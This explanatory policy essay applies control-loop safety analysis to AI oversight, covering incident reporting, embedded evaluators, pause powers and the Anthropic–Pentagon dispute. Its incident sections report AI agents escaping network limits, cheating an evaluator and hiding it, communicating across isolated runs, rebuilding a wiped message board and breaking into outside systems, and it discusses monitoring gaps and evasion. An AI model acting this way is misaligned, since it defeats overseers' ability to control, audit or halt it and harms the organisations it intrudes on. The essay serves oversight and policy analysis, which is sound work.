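A ministry that sets minimum safeguards for hospitals' AI agents must also find out whether hospitals use them and whether they protect patients. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a theory of accidents around this need. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which each level acts to keep the one below within safe limits and needs feedback to learn whether the action worked. When control is inadequate, an accident can happen even if every part works as designed.

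*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to AI. A control loop consists of a controller, its actions, the thing it controls, and feedback. The controller acts on its picture of the current situation, whether or not that picture is true. For example, a hospital manager who believes that doctors read every letter the assistant drafts has no reason to restrict it, and will keep believing this until a test with planted errors shows otherwise.

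### Drawing the loops

Leveson's method for analysing hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses people want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. For the hospital's note-summarising assistant, one loss is a patient harmed by a wrong dose. The matching hazard is a doctor having only 43 seconds to read a draft that contains a wrong dose.

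The next step is to draw a box for each party, with an arrow down for every action and an arrow up for the feedback on it. The table lists the main loops for the hospital's assistant.

| Who acts | Action | Feedback needed | How the feedback can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulator | Requires a doctor to approve every letter | How many planted errors doctors catch | The hospital sends its written policy instead |
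| Authority that supervises models | Requires the laboratory to test and to report incidents | Test records and incident reports | The laboratory sends only a summary |
| Laboratory | Trains and updates the model | Errors that appear in real use | The laboratory never sees the hospital's drafts |
| Software company | Chooses the model version and builds the settings | Error reports from all its hospitals | Each hospital treats its errors as isolated slips |
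| Hospital | Sets permissions and staffing | Logs and samples of drafts | Nobody has time to read them |

It helps to label each arrow with the time the message takes. Suppose 50 hospitals each use the assistant for 50,000 letters a year, and an update raises the rate of dangerous errors to one in a thousand letters, or about seven dangerous drafts a day. If the hospitals take five days to report errors, the software company ten more to see the pattern, and the laboratory another 15 to correct the model, doctors will have received about 205 dangerous drafts. If the company can return to the previous version as soon as it sees the pattern, the number falls to about 103.

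STPA then examines each action for four ways it could be unsafe. Applied to the hospital's power to suspend the assistant, they are:

- Nobody suspends the assistant when it has become dangerous.
- Staff suspend it when doing so causes harm, for example on a night when nobody is free to write letters by hand and patients go home without instructions.
- Staff suspend it too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as after the letters have gone out.
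- The suspension ends too soon or lasts too long, as when staff switch the assistant back on before anyone has tested the correction.

A rule to suspend the assistant whenever it is unsafe deals only with the first of these. The last step of the method is to work out how each unsafe action could happen, and the cause is often missing or late feedback.

### Gaps in the published frameworks

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to study a hypothetical laboratory whose AI agent writes code for the company's own software. They based this typical company on safety frameworks, laws and reports on models, and assumed that it had serious safeguards, including monitoring and human review of code. They counted control as lost when people could no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or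 halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

The STECA method treats the published frameworks as a design and checks whether every control has someone in charge and feedback to guide them. It found about 50 points that were incomplete or needed checking. The documents were fairly detailed on access controls, monitoring and code review, but named nobody responsible for four tasks: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting the system, and reporting incidents. California law covers the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders could reasonably expect to be able to check who does them.

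The documents also named someone who could widen an agent's use but nobody who could narrow it. The laboratories may have such people without naming them in public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But a hospital or regulator reading the framework would not know whom to warn.

In one scenario identified using STPA, the safety team orders the agent to stop only after it has done the damage, because the decision procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. The researchers questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act.

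Analysts use the remaining method, FRAM, to find how ordinary variations in work can combine into a danger without any control failing. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code. The reviewer may also read the agent's explanation first and then confirm it instead of judging the code independently. If the agent also writes many of the tests, its mistakes can become part of the standard people use to judge its later work.

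Carlucci and colleagues describe a drift like the one Rasmussen saw in industrial accidents. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never detected a problem, and the amount of code grows with no increase in reviewers. Because one set of policies governs the agent, the reviewers and the monitors, all the safeguards can weaken together. A new model can suddenly create a similar gap if the monitors are still suited to the old one.

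They recommend that laboratories report how much agent activity they monitor, how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions are in force and for how long. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes two simpler figures, the time a laboratory takes to build a system and the time it takes to check it. A regulator could track either set each quarter to detect drift that a single reading of a framework cannot reveal.

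### How far to trust these methods

FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how they are supposed to work. They have not confirmed that any of their patterns occurs in a real laboratory. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered, and they accept that other analysts could draw the loops differently. They did not rank the hazards because they had no data on frequency or severity. A laboratory can use the results as a good list of questions, but not to measure its risk.

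FRAM assumes that people and machines do their best under imperfect conditions, and an agent that changes its behaviour to avoid monitoring breaks this assumption. Barrett and colleagues likewise do not address whether an AI system's goals match its developers' intentions. They analysed a simple loop with one controller, leaving out groups of agents and systems that modify their own training. They consider it an open question whether the approach would work for far more capable AI.

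In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are more confident that older safety research applies. They argue that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, incentives and technology, so a good score on a model test cannot establish it. They also argue that disasters such as Chernobyl and the Challenger explosion were not freak accidents, because people had known about the hazards and organisations had not acted on them. These failures are a reason to use control loops, but they also show the limits of such loops, because a manager can receive a clear warning and ignore it.

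### Documents and incident reports

The channels in the table below carry different kinds of warning. Several European deadlines come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Channel | Who has the duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of a model | Model provider, under the AI Act | Before others build on it; 14 days to answer further questions under the Code | Firms that build on the model |
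| Serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk | Model provider, under the AI Act | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Serious incident with a high-risk system | System provider, under the AI Act; deployers must alert the provider immediately | Normally 15 days, ten after a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority |
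| Critical safety incident in California | Developer of a frontier model, under SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Critical safety incident in New York, from 2027 | Large developer, under the RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Outside evaluation | Nobody, in most American cases | None | Whoever the contract allows |
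| Whistleblower's report in the EU | The employer or authority that receives it | Seven days to acknowledge it, normally three months to respond | Authorised staff, who must protect the person's identity |

Until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, a hospital that finds a dangerous fault in its assistant must rely on its contract, medical safety rules and data protection law. It should write the software company's emergency contact into its procedures, because a doctor who discovers a wrong dose at night will not search the company's terms for a contact.

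Of these warnings, only documentation normally arrives before anything goes wrong. It can still mislead when readers assume that a result from one use applies to another. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing pointed regulators to the good record of similar flight software in a military tanker. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. Similarly, a hospital cannot use a laboratory's result on medical exam questions to judge how well the model copies doses from handwritten notes.

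The definition of a reportable incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers without injuring anyone, that may not count. The state office publishes only anonymised, combined information once a year, so a hospital is unlikely to learn from it that its supplier had an incident last month.

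Britain requires no such reports, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted among the gaps in the country's arrangements.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outside evaluator can notice problems that a laboratory has missed or would prefer not to report. California makes laboratories disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

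Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells services in this field and wants to work inside laboratories. Still, the point about timing is hard to dispute.

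An earlier trial gave evaluators partial access to AI companies' internal information. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR assessed the risk from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Except where the report notes otherwise, they withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

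In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the hidden text.

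Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture's position is more awkward because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. An evaluator that hopes to sell more consulting has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody asks it to.

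OpenAI has so far fallen short of its promise. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
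- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and assess the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The nonprofit Transluce has much narrower access to OpenAI than an employee does, as its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains. Its staff get six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full report, but regulators and customers will not learn from it about models that have not reached the market.

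Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, involving six people over four months. Apollo may publish what it hears from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

In the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and expects to deepen the work. Transluce intends to follow its pilot with broader access in early 2027, though the two organisations have not settled the details.

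A separate METR review suggests that outside evaluators can check a company's public risk report against the private version, but only if they have access to both. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

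But readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but they are stronger reasons to withhold the evidence from rivals than from a public authority that can keep secrets.

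### Whistleblowers

Employees may see a problem before any evaluator knows where to look. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A nurse at the hospital or an engineer at a testing contractor has no such rights under SB 53, though more general whistleblower laws may protect them.

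In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and people can report them directly to an authority. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers British whistleblower protection insufficient. A British engineer worried about a model that no law forbids may not know which official to tell or what that official could do.

Evaluators inside a laboratory could give employees another way to raise concerns, but only if they can talk privately. At OpenAI, if an employee approaches the evaluator Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reposts an NPR report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. That helps with planned interviews, but the company's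 involvement would probably deter an employee who does not want managers to know about the conversation.

Jacob Coxon gave his warning by resigning, which attracted attention but ended his access to new evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast him with Evan Hubinger, who leads stress tests of alignment at Anthropic. Hubinger stayed and has said publicly that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories record objections before each important decision and that a supervisor keep the objectors' names confidential. Junior employees could then object without risking their chance of promotion, and the record would show whether anyone answered.

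### Three incidents in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. The failure was in passing the warning from the developer to the public authority.

If the developer had discovered the access immediately, the European Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 23 June, and California's 15-day deadline on 3 July. But the report would not have gone to Australia under either set of rules, and California's might not have covered an intrusion that injured nobody. Both deadlines also start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that reads its logs late can report an incident months later without missing either deadline. Requiring developers to review the logs of risky tests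 within, say, a week would close this gap.

The developer could have told the Australian government as soon as it knew about the intrusion. The agency that ran the system might also have noticed the access in its own logs. OpenAI later brought in outside assessors, a step ITPro links to the summer's incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. Assessors may help a developer notice the next intrusion sooner, but their contracts don't give foreign governments a right to be told about it.

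The Hugging Face case involved a failure inside the developer, OpenAI. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established.

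The feedback therefore existed, but the engineers misunderstood the situation. OpenAI could have corrected this by making one person responsible for collecting odd signals from all its tests and by setting a deadline for explaining each one. A regulator could not have done so because it did not have the traffic records.

OpenAI's first correction also failed. The company rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of testing restarting. In Leveson's terms, the suspension ended too soon, before anyone had established that the correction worked. OpenAI later paused some training, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, documented the incident independently. Other laboratories could then compare that account with their own records.

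The third case began at a contractor. Laboratories hire the security firm Irregular to test how well their models can attack computer systems, and ITPro names it as the source of configuration errors behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its test transcripts. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and entered real organisations' systems without permission.

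The laboratories acted as if the test environment was sealed, and no feedback between them and their contractor, Irregular, corrected this in time. Irregular could have checked that the environment was sealed before each run, and each laboratory could have demanded proof or watched for outside traffic. The laboratories also had the same weakness but did not share warnings about it. If one of them had spotted the fault and told Irregular, the firm could have alerted the others.

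Anthropic's search was the clearest change afterwards, and Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents. The search started only because a competitor, OpenAI, disclosed its report. This is good evidence for passing incident reports between developers as well as up to authorities. If a regulator had received OpenAI's report in confidence and not shared it, Anthropic would have had no prompt to look.

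### What more reporting costs

The size of Anthropic's search shows how easily warnings can overwhelm people. Reading all 141,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 11,750 hours, or about seven people's work for a year. Software can do most of the reading, but if it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the transcripts, staff would have to check about 1,400 false alarms to find four real incidents. At half an hour each, that would take 700 hours, and after so many false alarms staff may well dismiss a real incident.

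Evaluators face the same problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with a laboratory's documents. He sells security services and offers no data, but six people cannot read everything a large laboratory produces. Evaluators will do better by choosing a few questions in advance and publishing a list of what they did not examine.

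A hospital can reduce the load by sorting its reports. Staff could phone the software company at once about a wrong dose that reached a patient, send a weekly count of the dangerous drafts doctors caught, and leave out spelling mistakes. The company should also tell the hospital what it did with the reports, because staff who never hear back will eventually stop sending them.

Reports also create legal risk. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident just one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A company's lawyers could conclude that a shorter list of incidents would have been safer. Fear of lawsuits may then stop engineers from recording small, puzzling signals like those OpenAI's engineers saw in May.

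Aviation has a partial remedy. In the United States, pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop an authority from using a promptly filed report as grounds for a penalty, while keeping the developer liable for the harm itself, so that it still has a reason to prevent it.

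Finally, reports can leak, and a full account of an incident may contain patients' records, trade secrets or a description of a weakness that attackers could use. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing the loss of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Carlucci and colleagues recommend giving the public combined or redacted figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor who keeps it confidential.

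That division would leave out the hospital, which needs more than an annual average but doesn't need the laboratory's secrets. The laboratory could send it a short notice through the software company, stating the affected model version, the kind of task that goes wrong and what to do until a correction arrives. A notice that version 4.2 sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams would help an attacker very little, and the hospital's pharmacists could start checking doses the same morning.

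## Settling who can stop a system when levels disagree

The hospital's pharmacists can respond to a warning by checking doses, but they may also want the assistant switched off, while the software company wants to keep it running until a correction arrives. Someone then needs the final say, which requires both the technical ability to stop the system and the authority to order a shutdown. These often belong to different people.

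### Ability, authority and a test for both

Rosenbacke and colleagues call these technical and institutional control. The letters may keep going out because an engineer at the software company who could turn the assistant off in a minute needs a manager's permission first. They may also keep going out because the hospital's medical director has full authority to suspend the assistant but no account that can do it.

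They propose a test for any organisation that claims someone can stop its system. Its answer must include four things:

- the name of a person with defined authority, not a committee or a job title
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will take effect
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that the organisation has used, or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that it has done neither

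A hospital fails if it says only that "our safety committee can suspend the assistant at any time", because it hasn't said who holds that power, since when, how often they have changed decisions that staff challenged, or how long a rehearsal took and who watched it. It would pass if it could say that Dr Helen Marsh has had the power to suspend the assistant since 1 March, that she changed three of the 11 decisions staff challenged last year, and that a rehearsal in June, watched by the regulator, took 14 minutes.

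A high number of stops may mean that the person in charge is alert, or that the system keeps going wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore care more about decisions that changed before a stop was needed. They also warn that a power can exist for years without anyone using it when it matters. The Swiss financial regulator used many of its powers against Credit Suisse but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

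A rehearsal is an inexpensive test that is hard to satisfy with vague language. But stopping a real training run may cost a laboratory millions and let competitors overtake it, so a successful rehearsal is better evidence that the switch works than that anyone would use it. The researchers offer no evidence that organisations that pass have fewer accidents, and they say that the theories they draw on do not prove their measures will work.

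### Who can stop what today

The answer depends on what needs stopping and where.

| What to stop | Who has the technical means | EU authorities | UK authorities | US authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Laboratory, or whoever runs its computers | No express power | No power | No general power |
| Release of a model | Laboratory | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | No power | No general power |
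| One customer's access | Laboratory or cloud host | Indirectly, by restricting the model or system | No AI-specific power | Government can end its own purchases and bar its contractors |
| A running deployment | Deployer; laboratory or host if they run the model | National authorities can order withdrawal of a dangerous system | Only under other laws, such as data protection | Courts and sector regulators, under other laws |

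The European Commission has the clearest power over models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses, up to the same limit as for withholding documents. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, it can make the offer binding. The article does not mention halting a training run, and a recall would achieve little after an open-weight release.

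In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, including weak control over training and use inside laboratories, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, and a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. If the AI Security Institute concluded that a model was dangerous and the laboratory disagreed, the laboratory's view would therefore prevail. Regulators can still stop some uses for other reasons. For instance, the Information Commissioner can order a hospital to stop processing patients' data unlawfully.

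American law mostly works after the event. California's SB 53 lets the state seek penalties but does not give officials the power to shut a system down, and federal review before release is voluntary. Regulators can sometimes get a particular use banned. In a 2023 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The federal government's quickest tool is its own buying power, which it used against Anthropic in 2026.

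### Stops that laboratories ordered themselves

With so few outside powers, the laboratories themselves ordered the main stops of 2026.

| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Length | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | The Hugging Face intrusion and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; case by case for the rest | METR and Redwood Research examined the intrusion, but had no say over restarting |
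| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The same | One run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI, using its own agents as attackers |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Public release planned for October | Open-ended when reported | OpenAI; the public learned of it from the press |
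| Anthropic, August | Followed its models' intrusions during outside tests | Outside cybersecurity tests; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic; METR investigated the intrusions later |

The companies made all these decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's account of the summer's pauses, gives reasons, durations and technical changes, but lists only OpenAI as its author. It would pass most of the test, since OpenAI clearly used its power to stop, but it does not identify a person who ordered the pause or could have refused to end it. *Path to Astra* later gave the restart date of OpenAI's largest run. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic described its halt in *Improving our alignment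 and security efforts*.

These stops were expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. Many research tasks stayed paused after the two weeks, until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Laboratories can evidently stop some work when they are alarmed enough, even while rivals continue.

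OpenAI also set a rule for stopping later runs. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they have not confirmed a breach. The rule has two weaknesses. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign, so an hour could pass before anyone acts. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds would take 360 steps in that time. OpenAI also does not explain who decides if the research team calls the alarm false and the security team disagrees.

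The September pause ended on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI first had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, broke out, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Before restarting, OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened network limits and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, but routes that take more effort may remain.

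Outsiders could not confirm that the environment was safe. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The company loses money during a pause, so it has the strongest reason to believe that its repairs have worked. Requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs before training resumed would have given the public much better evidence, though it would have made the pause longer.

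### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, was both the authority and the customer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed history of the dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. For two years these limits caused no recorded alarm. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July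 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by declaring it a supply-chain risk, which would let the government shut it out of its systems. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

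Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company. Formal designations under two statutes followed in March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

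Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because one of the statutes sends disputes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mainly for Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating its First Amendment right to free speech. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before acting, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei the day after the designation became final to say that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, according to Mondaq.

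The government won the second case on 25 September, by two judges to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and these had more than once blocked government users' requests. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

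The evidence of refusals was thin. One incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's remedy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the special government version once it was in use. The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

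On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, but the forecast rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

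### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different statutes.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last, catch-all act on the list | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |
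| Effect | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion from Pentagon work stays in force |

A company that openly defends its contract terms is hard to describe as an adversary engaged in subversion. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate shaping of a product, it can include training a model to refuse a task, however good the reason. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions but held that the statute before them depends on what Anthropic does, not why. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that "manipulate" should mean something similarly hostile to the other items in its list, which begins with sabotage and malicious acts.

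The wording of the statutes does not explain every difference between the two judgments. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, whereas the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The courts also differed on whether Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first. Both judgments can be in force because they concern separate government actions and neither court is above the other, but their accounts of the government's motives are hard to reconcile.

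The bans also differ in reach. The appeals ruling covers Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but does not bar Anthropic from other government work. Even the first designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

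National Law Review's first article warns that, under the broad reading, the government could treat an ordinary software company as a risk because it can send updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a laboratory that can withdraw a faulty model. European law expects providers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but American procurement law may now allow the government to exclude them for having that ability.

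### Whether a supplier may limit a government's use

The best argument for the Pentagon is that it is accountable to voters, who can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals court, argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The court's majority similarly said that the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). A commander also needs to know before an operation starts what a system will do.

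Anthropic's best argument is about knowledge and consent. It trained and tested Claude, and concluded that the model was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring surveillance to be "lawful" may offer Americans little protection. Anthropic could not stop a Pentagon operation, because its limit on use was only contractual and it could neither enforce the limit technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers, which makes it difficult to call one company's refusal a veto.

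The two arguments mostly answer different questions. The government should decide whether to carry out a lawful operation, and a company should be free to decide what it sells. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and Anthropic never disputed this. The harder question is whether the government may do more than choose another supplier. Henderson raises the strong objection that a contractor that openly holds to a lawful limit would have to drop it or risk being labelled a threat to national security. Such a power would discourage suppliers from reporting what their models cannot safely do, which the military needs to know.

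The Pentagon's case would be much stronger against a supplier that hid its limits, or changed them after soldiers had come to depend on the system. The majority feared something like this, since later training could turn a contract term into a refusal by the model. A contract could address that fear by requiring the supplier to list every trained refusal, freeze the approved version, and let the customer test any update before installing it.

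### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

The dispute became so damaging partly because neither side had settled what would happen if they disagreed. A contract or regulation can settle this in advance by setting a default for what happens to the system during a dispute.

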